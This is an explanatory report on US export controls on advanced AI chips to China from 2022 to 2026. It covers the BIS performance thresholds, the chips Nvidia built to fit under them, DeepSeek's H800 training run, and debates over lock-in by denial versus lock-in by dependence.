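# US export controls on advanced AI chips to China: Blackwell, the H200 and technological lock-in

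## What the controls cover and what lock-in means

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time applicants could expect a refusal. The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. It tightened the chip controls in 2023, and in January 2025 it drew up a worldwide licensing scheme, which the next administration dropped within months. In January 2026 it opened a route to China for the H200, an older chip from the American company Nvidia, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

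These changes reflect a disagreement about how to keep an American lead in AI. Some people want the licensing office to block chip sales so that China cannot catch up, while others want it to approve them so that Chinese companies keep building their products on American technology. Both camps hope to create lock-in, a position that is hard to leave or reverse.

### Accelerators and the few firms that make them

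The chips in question are accelerators, processors built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. A neural network consists mostly of tables of numbers, called weights, and running it means multiplying tables of input data by those weights, layer after layer. Each entry in the result is computed by repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Most of these steps don't depend on one another, so an accelerator can carry out many thousands at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time.

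An accelerator's arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives late, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, with a transfer rate of 4.8 terabytes a second.

A single H200 is of little use for a frontier model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so it needs fifteen H200s to hold it. Training requires even more memory, but the main obstacle is time. At its peak of about 990 trillion operations a second, one H200 would take some 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand of them, working at 40 per cent of their peak, would finish in about a month. They would have to exchange intermediate results throughout, which is why the H200 also has links to neighbouring chips that carry 900 gigabytes a second.

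Quantity can make up for quality in AI chips, up to a point, which matters for export control. A buyer who cannot get the best chip can use a larger number of weaker ones, but this takes more electricity, networking equipment and engineers' time. A buyer can also get the same computing power (known in the industry as compute) without owning the chips or keeping them in its own country, through remote access, usually by renting space in someone else's data centre.

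Very few firms can make an advanced accelerator. Nvidia dominates design, and AMD is its main American rival. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, mostly for their own data centres. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so they send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the processors and joins them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all HBM. TSMC depends on American makers of etching, deposition and inspection equipment, and on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

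A newcomer would need many years to replace any one of these firms, so a government that can direct a few of them can largely decide who gets advanced compute. Washington has direct authority over only some of them. For the others, it relies on persuasion and on laws that apply unusually far beyond US borders.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The legal authority for the controls comes from the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. It requires the President to control exports of items under US jurisdiction, re-exports of those items from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, whether an American or a foreigner makes the shipment. BIS implements these controls through regulations.

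The Act's statement of policy gives reasons both to restrict exports and to allow them. Congress wanted to preserve America's "qualitative military superiority" and to keep other countries from getting any item that would add significantly to their "military potential" at the expense of US security. But it also declared that national security requires American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing, that such leadership requires American companies to compete in world markets, and that officials must keep checking whether the controls harm that leadership. It also warned that controls imposed by one country alone work less well when foreign suppliers offer the same item. Officials may use the authority only to further all these objectives together, so they can cite the statute either to withhold a chip or to allow its sale. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control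 Reform Act of 2018*, a 2021 Congressional Research Service report, described the balance between security and export competitiveness as a problem that had occupied Congress and the executive for decades.

BIS gives each kind of item on the Commerce Control List an entry number. Powerful accelerators fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the use. China is in Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo.

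When an exporter needs a licence, the chance of getting one depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of denial to most applications to send the newly listed chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for the H200 but moved it and chips of similar or lower performance to case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions.

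BIS expected that change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is no longer the default. A presumption of denial works partly by discouraging companies from applying, so a count of refusals will understate how much trade the policy stops.

BIS can also issue rules quickly, because the 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft and wait for comments. Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect six days before the text appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking machines and stockpile supercomputer parts. A later administration could use the same exemption to reverse the rules just as quickly, though that would not necessarily reverse their effects.

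TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the controls would achieve little if US law applied only within the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends it abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item comes under US export regulations if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is.

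The term "major component" sets a low bar. In February 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) clarified that it covers any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and that equipment used at any stage of production counts as essential. A single American inspection machine on a Taiwanese production line can be enough to meet this definition.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an accelerator and orders it from TSMC. TSMC's plant contains American etching machines of a kind that the rule specifies, so the finished chip comes under US regulations. Whether TSMC needs a licence then depends on the chip's classification and destination. If the chip is fast enough for entry 3A090 and is going to China, TSMC must apply to BIS, even though no American company is party to the sale and the chip never enters the United States. BIS created two rules of this type in October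 2022, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers, and widened a third that applies to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that face special licensing requirements.

The rule depends on American equipment and software being hard to avoid. In comments on the 2022 controls, companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the burden might lead foreign manufacturers to design American content out of their products. If enough of them did, the rule would cover fewer and fewer foreign-made products.

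### Measuring a chip

A list entry needs a number that separates chips that need a licence from those that do not. Since 2023 the main one has been total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS introduced after companies complained that they could calculate its first measure in several ways. The definition, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

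TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it makes different number formats comparable, since a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If the result still differs between formats, the highest one counts.

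The H200 makes a good worked example, with one trap in it. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that rate assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips weights that are zero and so gets through the work twice as fast. BIS counts only dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing. The dense rate is half the advertised one, or about 990 trillion. Data sheets already count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the 2 in the formula is already inside that figure, and what remains is to multiply by the bit length:

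990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit row of the data sheet gives the same result, since half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 times 8 is about 15,800. The 64-bit format gives only about 4,300, so it doesn't affect the result. The H200's total is therefore more than three times 4,800, the threshold for the strictest tier of control.

TPP measures only peak arithmetic speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, its predecessor in the Hopper generation, but nearly twice the memory and 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. In a test with Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta, Nvidia reported that the H200 produced 1.9 times as much output as the H100. This was partly because the H200 processed requests in batches of 32 and the H100 in batches of 8; extra memory allows larger batches. The figure is a preliminary one from the seller, based on a test that suits the H200, and other workloads would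 show a smaller gain. Still, two chips with the same TPP can perform quite differently in use, and in January 2026 BIS set a limit on memory bandwidth alongside the one on TPP.

A second weakness of TPP is that designers can get round it by making chips smaller. A designer could divide the H200's processor into four equal chips and sell them separately. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800, and a customer could buy four and wire them together. To block this, the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2023 added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H200's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Each of the four smaller chips would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19.

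The area in that calculation includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process to the package. Spreading the same circuits over a larger area of modern silicon does lower it, but wastes expensive factory capacity on every chip.

### What officials say the controls are for

In October 2022 the stated purpose of the controls was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also named the surveillance of citizens. The bureau thought China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, made the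 problem worse because exporters could no longer tell how each customer would use a chip. This uncertainty is the argument for controlling a whole class of chip rather than a list of military customers.

BIS listed these uses without estimating how much computing each one takes. Those estimates matter because some military work runs on modest hardware, and a limit on frontier accelerators would barely affect it. In the 2023 revision, BIS tied its case more closely to AI, arguing that the largest models could improve weapons design, battlefield awareness, target recognition and cyberattacks, and that chips below the original limits were still good enough to train them.

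By January 2026 the emphasis had shifted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's H200 rule cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and the security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, went further, saying in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump gave economic reasons. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, quoted him on jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers.

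In 2022 officials treated selling a powerful chip to China as harmful to national security, but in 2026 they treated selling a fairly powerful one, under conditions, as possibly contributing to it. Calling this a switch from security to commerce would oversimplify it, because concern for American technology leadership was already in the 2018 Act and BIS repeated it in 2023.

None of these documents bases its case on "lock-in", a term used mostly by analysts. Officials speak of superiority, leadership, military modernisation and the technology ecosystem. The term is still useful because it turns those rather loose aims into an answerable question about how hard it would be to undo a control's effects.

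### Two ways to lock in a lead

The idea of lock-in comes from economics. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard to show how a standard can outlast the reasons for adopting it. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and after some decades nobody could gain by switching alone. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed David's claim that a better keyboard had lost out. But a standard can be hard to leave even if it was always the best one, and this difficulty is what matters for export controls.

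W. Brian Arthur put the mechanism into a simple model in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Some users naturally prefer A and others B, but each also gains an amount r for every earlier user of the technology they pick, since a popular technology has more software, more trained people and more fixes for its faults. Consider a user who values B at b and A at only a. She will nonetheless choose A once

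a + r·n(A) > b + r·n(B), or equivalently n(A) − n(B) > (b − a)/r

where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier users. If A's head start ever passes that point, everyone who arrives afterwards chooses A and the gap only widens. This is what economists mean by increasing returns. The larger r is, the smaller the head start that settles the matter.

Switching costs also lock in customers who have already chosen a product. A customer using product A will move to product B only when B is better by more than the cost of moving. The standard example in AI is CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, on which programmers have built libraries and tools since 2007. Moving to another maker's chips means rewriting code, testing it again, finding the places where it now runs slowly, and retraining the people who maintain it.

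The cost of leaving CUDA varies among developers. Those who work in a high-level framework such as PyTorch, which hides much of the hardware, have less to rewrite than a laboratory with hand-tuned code. The number of chips a company buys matters more. If a full move costs $50 million in engineering, a company with 1,000 chips would spend $50,000 per chip, which few would pay, while a company with 100,000 chips would spend $500 per chip. On these made-up but not absurd numbers, the largest Chinese buyers, the ones Washington cares most about, are the easiest to move off CUDA.

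Advocates of restriction want to make a lead durable by keeping a rival from the chips it would need to catch up, which can be called lock-in by denial. This form of lock-in relies on increasing returns to compute. More compute yields better models, which bring in revenue and speed up research, and both lead to more compute. If that loop is strong, a rival held back for a few years may fall further behind, and every chip sold to it shortens the lead. This argument implies selling the rival no chips that would significantly help it catch up.

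Lock-in by dependence means keeping buyers on American chips and software so that switching becomes costly. Its advocates worry about the loop in Arthur's model. If Chinese developers lose access to technology A, here American chips, they all become users of B, chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers. B then gains the customers, bug reports and software it lacked, perhaps enough to pass the tipping point and compete abroad. Advocates therefore favor selling enough American chips that writing code for Chinese ones stays unattractive. Kessler's remark about the technology ecosystem fits this reasoning, although he did not say that Chinese buyers would become dependent.

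The two arguments can both be right about their mechanisms and still conflict, because a shipment of H200s adds to both China's compute and CUDA's user base. Which effect is larger depends partly on what China would do without the shipment. If Chinese chipmakers cannot produce enough accelerators for years, however many orders they have, denial deprives China of a great deal of compute, and the threat of strong Chinese competitors is distant. If they can expand quickly and lack only customers, denial gives them those customers. The balance also depends on Beijing. If the government pays for domestic chips and steers companies towards them, however good the American ones are, it can prevent most of the dependence that sales are supposed to create, while China still gets the compute.

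The dependence argument has another weakness. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it might one day cut off the supply, and a Chinese buyer who has watched the rules change several times since 2022 will expect it to. The sensible response is to buy American chips now while funding alternatives. Denial has a similar weakness, since the foreign direct product rule works only while foreign factories need American machines, and each use of the rule gives them a reason to look for non-American ones. Selling an older generation of chips while withholding the newest is an attempt to get some of both kinds of lock-in. It can work only if the older chip is good enough to keep Chinese developers on CUDA but not good enough to let them catch up, and no one has shown that such a chip exists.

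## The rules of 2022 and 2023 and the chips built to fit under them

In August 2022 US officials told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China its two best accelerators, the A100 and the newer H100. The public rule followed on 7 October, and by early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a substitute that needed no licence. Nvidia did much the same after BIS tightened the rule a year later. Both times the rule specified which aspects of a chip officials would measure, and Nvidia's engineers reduced those and as little else as they could.

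### October 2022: two tests and a way round them

The Bureau of Industry and Security originally required a licence under entry 3A090 only for chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was transferring 600 gigabytes of data a second to and from other chips, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory. The second was a score of 4,800 on an early version of TPP, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

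The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992 when 312 is multiplied by 16, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The thresholds were therefore just low enough to cover a chip that Chinese laboratories were already buying.

The case for measuring link speed is that chips training a model together have to keep swapping results, so a fast chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting. A limit on link speed should therefore hurt large training clusters and leave smaller commercial uses mostly alone.

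But the controls covered only chips that met both tests, so a designer could avoid them by failing either one, and would naturally choose the one that required the smaller sacrifice. Nvidia chose to slow the links. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and its AI arithmetic unchanged. In March 2023 Nvidia followed with the H800, an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. It also removed nearly all of the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation (including the weapons calculations that worried BIS) but hardly at all for AI. For AI work the H800 was as fast as the H100, with the same TPP.

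BIS had anticipated software limits, so the entry covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher transfer rate. Nvidia therefore couldn't ship an ordinary A100 with a software lock on it. It had to reduce the transfer rate permanently, though the reduction could be small.

The slower links matter more when chips spend more of their time exchanging data. Suppose each training step takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic, and the exchanges take an H100 another 10. At 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, the exchanges take 22.5 milliseconds, and if the chips sit idle meanwhile, the step is about 11 per cent slower. If the exchanges originally take as long as the arithmetic, the step goes from 200 milliseconds to 325, which is a serious handicap. In either case, engineers can avoid much of the loss if they can run the exchanges during the arithmetic. The 2022 rule therefore most constrained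 the buyers with the least engineering skill, who were probably not its intended targets.

### October 2023: dropping the bandwidth test

After a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips not covered by the rule could train AI models nearly as well as those it covered. In October 2023, it removed interconnect bandwidth from the criteria for restricting chips. The National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023) listed this removal first among the changes to the chip limits. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the bandwidth test, but the text it adopted for 3A090 does not include one. Computing performance alone could now trigger the licence requirement, so the A800 and H800 lost their exemption.

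To stop designers from splitting a large chip into small ones, BIS paired TPP with performance density, in an entry with two tiers. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter tier, if it has either

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

It falls under 3A090.b if it has either

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or
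- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and the area of Nvidia's largest processors has a density of about 5.9, so the density limit of 5.92 in effect applies the old standard to smaller chips.

An exporter needed a licence to sell data-centre chips in the stricter tier to China, and could expect a refusal. For those in 3A090.b, it could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether it could sell them without a licence. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres fell outside the entry unless their TPP reached 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, was above that threshold, with a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023 the company released a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

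The table applies both rules to three data-centre chips, using the specifications that Nvidia gives for them.

| | A100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Processor area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Link speed (GB per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| October 2022 rule | licence | no licence | no licence |
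| October 2023 rule | licence (3A090.a) | licence (3A090.a) | no licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new rule, which left chip designers three ways to sell in China without a licence or a notification. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 could have any density. Between 1,600 and 2,400, its density had to stay under 3.2. Between 2,400 and 4,800, its density had to stay under 1.6, so a chip just short of 4,800 would need 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, nearly four full-size processors, which nobody would build. The best option was a TPP just under 2,400 on a processor of at least about 740 square millimetres, and Nvidia already had one of 814. The H20 is a full-size Hopper processor with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, and its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold.

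Nvidia prepared two smaller chips at the same time. The L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, just below the limit of 1,600. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,900, but its density of 3.1 was below the density limit.

### Why anyone wanted an H20

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, so it would take between six and seven H20s to match one H100 on work limited by arithmetic, as most training is. But the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, and it has the full 900-gigabyte-per-second links that the H800 had lost. BIS had stopped using link speed as a criterion and had never used memory bandwidth as one, so Nvidia had no reason to cut either.

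When a chip runs a trained model, memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight in use from memory but does only two operations with each. An H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, so for a model with 70 billion one-byte weights it needs 17.5 milliseconds per token to read the weights and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. The H100 does the arithmetic far more quickly but needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights. For a single user, the H20 is therefore faster, at 57 tokens a second against the H100's 48.

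Serving many users together reduces the H20's advantage, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for everyone. With 37 users, the H20 spends as long on arithmetic as on reading. The H100 matches its speed at around 44 users and is increasingly faster beyond that. This calculation is idealised. Real systems also have to read each user's stored conversation from memory, which favours the H20, and process each user's prompt before answering, which takes a lot of arithmetic and favours the H100. Even so, a rule written around training had left on sale a chip that was good for running models.

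That gap then became more valuable. In early 2025 DeepSeek's low-cost models became very popular in China, and Stephen Nellis of Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had increased their H20 orders to meet the demand. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer also require more of the work that the H20 does well.

### DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek had trained the model behind much of that demand on H800s, which Nvidia had built to fit under the 2022 rules. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, so only 37 billion weights are active at a time. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of the whole cluster.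 At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million.

DeepSeek said plainly in its report that the $5.6 million excludes its earlier research and trial runs, but many people took it for the full cost of making the model. The figure is also based on a rental price, and owning such a cluster would cost tens of millions of dollars.

The figure for the final run is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training compute to predict that a model of this size should take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. These formulas can't show how many runs failed beforehand or what other chips DeepSeek owned.

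The report is also the best account of how a skilled team worked around the chips' reduced link speeds. Each server in DeepSeek's cluster held eight H800s, connected by Nvidia's own links, which DeepSeek rated at 160 gigabytes a second (Nvidia's figure of 400 counts both directions). A standard network connected the servers at 50 gigabytes a second. Because the model's experts were spread across different servers, tokens had to travel between them constantly, and these exchanges took about as long as the arithmetic. Without a workaround, the chips would have been idle about half the time.

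DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule that moves one batch's data while the chips compute on another. They limited each token to four servers and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle traffic. They also arranged memory to avoid splitting single matrices across chips, a common technique that depends heavily on the links inside a server. Separately, they did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed.

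Not all of this ingenuity was a response to export controls. The network between servers was the slowest part of the system, and an American company using H100s with the same network would have had the same problem. The H800 instead slowed the traffic inside each server.

A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives some idea of how much the slower links held DeepSeek back. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) put Llama's training at 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times DeepSeek's total, for comparable or worse performance. But Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about eleven times as many operations. The two companies therefore got roughly the same amount of useful work out of each chip-hour. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic should have given it an advantage, so the slower links may have reduced its efficiency.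 DeepSeek also had to write a lot of software to cope with them, but it was still able to train the model. Most of the reduction in chip-hours came from the design of the network, which export controls don't restrict.

Opponents of the controls took the run as proof that the controls had failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concluded more cautiously that controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing models near the frontier. Supporters could cite DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that cheaper training makes chips more valuable, because a company that learns to train a model for less will spend the savings on training a better one.

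The supporters have the stronger argument on one point, because DeepSeek's run tested the 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, and is weak evidence about the 2023 rule, which did not. Going by TPP, doing the same work in the same time would have taken nearly 14,000 H20s. A company the size of Tencent or Alibaba could still buy that many, though a firm like DeepSeek perhaps could not. Amodei's argument is sound, but it covers only the gap between the leaders and everyone else. If Washington is worried about a particular capability, such as help with cyberattacks, falling costs will eventually let a restricted buyer obtain it, and chip limits can only affect when.

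For a while, restricted access to advanced chips also gave DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, a reason to tie itself more closely to Nvidia. To get the most from its H800s, the company wrote parts of its code in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language beneath CUDA, and worked around the way these chips round 8-bit sums. None of that work carries over to Huawei chips.

### The H20 in 2025

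Nvidia sold the H20 through 2024 without needing a licence. On 9 April 2025 officials told the company that it needed one to send the chip to China, and on 14 April they said the requirement would last indefinitely. The news surprised investors. Data Center Dynamics noted that press reports earlier that week had claimed the Trump administration would spare the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. The same requirement applied to AMD's chip for China, the MI308, according to TrendForce, a market research firm.

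Officials left the published thresholds unchanged and imposed the new requirement by letter. In a stock market filing, Nvidia (2025) described the requirement as covering the H20 and any other chip that achieves its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". This wording closed the gap in the 2023 rule and avoided the mistake of 2022, because a chip was covered if it matched the H20 on either measure. To avoid the controls again, Nvidia would have had to cut the memory bandwidth that customers were paying for. Huang said in May that the company could not modify Hopper any further.

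The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer. BIS had restricted supplies for such machines since 2022, whatever the performance of the individual chips. It defines a supercomputer as a system that delivers at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). An H20 does about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,500 of them within that space would meet the definition. TrendForce relayed a report that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, possibly in breach of the rules.

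A group quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* thought that the machine used to train DeepSeek-V3 was probably in breach too. That claim is harder to support, because 2,048 H800s at about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second each come to 137 petaflops, well short of the 200-petaflop threshold. It could hold only if the machine was larger than DeepSeek described or if the operations were counted differently.

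Nvidia warned of up to about $5.5 billion in charges for H20 stock and purchase commitments. The sum was so large because the chip had no other market. Richard Windsor, an industry analyst cited by Mobile World Live, thought Nvidia was unlikely to sell a chip with so little computing power elsewhere. A customer who could buy an H100 or H200 would have little reason to want it. In its results for the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) put the actual charge at $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the letter arrived, and TipRanks (2025) quoted it as saying it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Without the new requirement, the H20 would have brought in about $7 billion that quarter, or 15 per cent of the company's revenue.

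The ban lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to talks with Beijing over rare-earth magnets. He also told the broadcaster CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", which amounts to an argument for lock-in by dependence.

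In August, President Trump confirmed that, as the price of selling to China, Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales there, and AMD the same share of its revenue from the MI308. Lawyers immediately questioned whether the arrangement was legal. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. At the pace of sales before the April letter, the government's share would have been about $690 million a quarter.

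The US government got almost nothing from the 15 per cent share it expected of H20 sales to China, because Beijing had already intervened. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, including hidden ways to track the chips or shut them down. Nvidia denied that any existed. During August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, especially for government work, as part of a wider turn towards domestic suppliers. Some Chinese customers had American licences by the end of that month, but Nvidia reported that it had shipped nothing under them. In the quarter that ended in October it sold about $50 million of H20s, of which 15 per cent would be $7.5 million.

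In April, Washington blocked a chip that Chinese companies were eager to buy. By August it was willing to allow sales, but Beijing was telling those companies not to buy the chip. It is hard to know how many they would have bought without that pressure, since Chinese chips had also improved, but the orders of early 2025 suggest a great many. Lutnick's remark can't have helped, because describing Chinese companies as future addicts gave Beijing an excellent reason to keep them from using the product.

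### How far each limit bound, and for how long

The 2022 thresholds barred legal sales of the A100 and H100 to China, but for almost a year they allowed chips with the same AI computing power. BIS had scheduled the replacement rule for 17 November 2023, but in late October the government told Nvidia that the change applied to its chips immediately. The 2023 thresholds were much stricter, cutting the computing power of the best chip Nvidia could freely sell by 85 per cent. They restricted training from then on, but hardly restricted running models until April 2025. The April letter stopped H20 sales completely, and politicians reversed it by July.

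Nvidia could respond so quickly to the first two limits because it made the A800, H800 and H20 by disabling some functions of existing processors, which takes far less time than the years needed to design a new chip. BIS took about a year to answer the A800 and nearly a year and a half to answer the H20. As long as sellers can adapt in weeks and regulators take a year, sellers will mostly treat a published threshold as a product specification.

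BIS could shorten the gap by measuring more properties of each chip and requiring a licence for any chip that is strong on any one of them. The April letter did roughly that. Such a rule would also cover chips that nobody wants to restrict, and it would give foreign customers another reason to look for suppliers beyond American reach. A broad instruction to refuse anything useful for frontier AI would be even harder to design around, but companies would not know in advance what they could sell.

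Even a perfect rule would apply only to future sales. The H800s that reached China in 2023 remained in use there, and DeepSeek finished V3 with them more than a year after BIS had closed the loophole. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists two more Chinese systems from 2025 that were trained on H800s. Baidu used 2,016 of them to train ERNIE 4.5, and MiniMax used 512 for three weeks to teach its M1 model to reason, at a stated cost of $530,000.

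## The AI Diffusion Rule and other countries' access to chips

By the end of 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had detailed rules for chips going to China and much looser ones for most other countries. Chinese companies used this gap to buy controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS also expected American developers to need large data centres abroad, where a frontier model would be easier to steal. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it tried to address both problems with a single worldwide rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, but BIS never enforced it. The Trump administration dropped the limits for most countries and negotiated separately with the Gulf states, which wanted the most chips.

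### Three groups of countries

By default, the rule required a licence for every destination. It applied to chips in the stricter tier of the control list, such as the H100, and to computers containing them. BIS then made exceptions based on where a buyer was located and where its parent company was headquartered.

Companies from 18 partner countries could keep buying chips without a licence. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments already worked to prevent diversion (moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country for which it was not licensed) and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Each buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies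 from outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.

For China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, BIS kept its existing presumption of denial.

That left a middle group of well over 100 countries, many of them close partners of the United States. It included 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, among them Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece, and 19 of the 32 members of NATO. It also included Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was, so a Polish company would have needed a licence even for a data centre in Berlin.

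### What the middle group could buy

BIS would normally approve licences for a middle-group country until the chips it had licensed there reached a total of 790 million TPP, and would refuse them after that. This was a running total for 2025 to 2027, so a country could not claim a fresh allocation each year. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which gives

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

BIS measured the allocation in computing power, so newer chips used it up faster. Nvidia's B200, an early Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country could have had about 22,000 of them.

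Fifty thousand H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. In early 2025, BIS used that number of operations to mark the most advanced models, yet it wrote that the allocation would let countries develop only models "short of the frontier". That makes sense if BIS expected the frontier to move a long way by 2027, or the chips to be divided among many owners.

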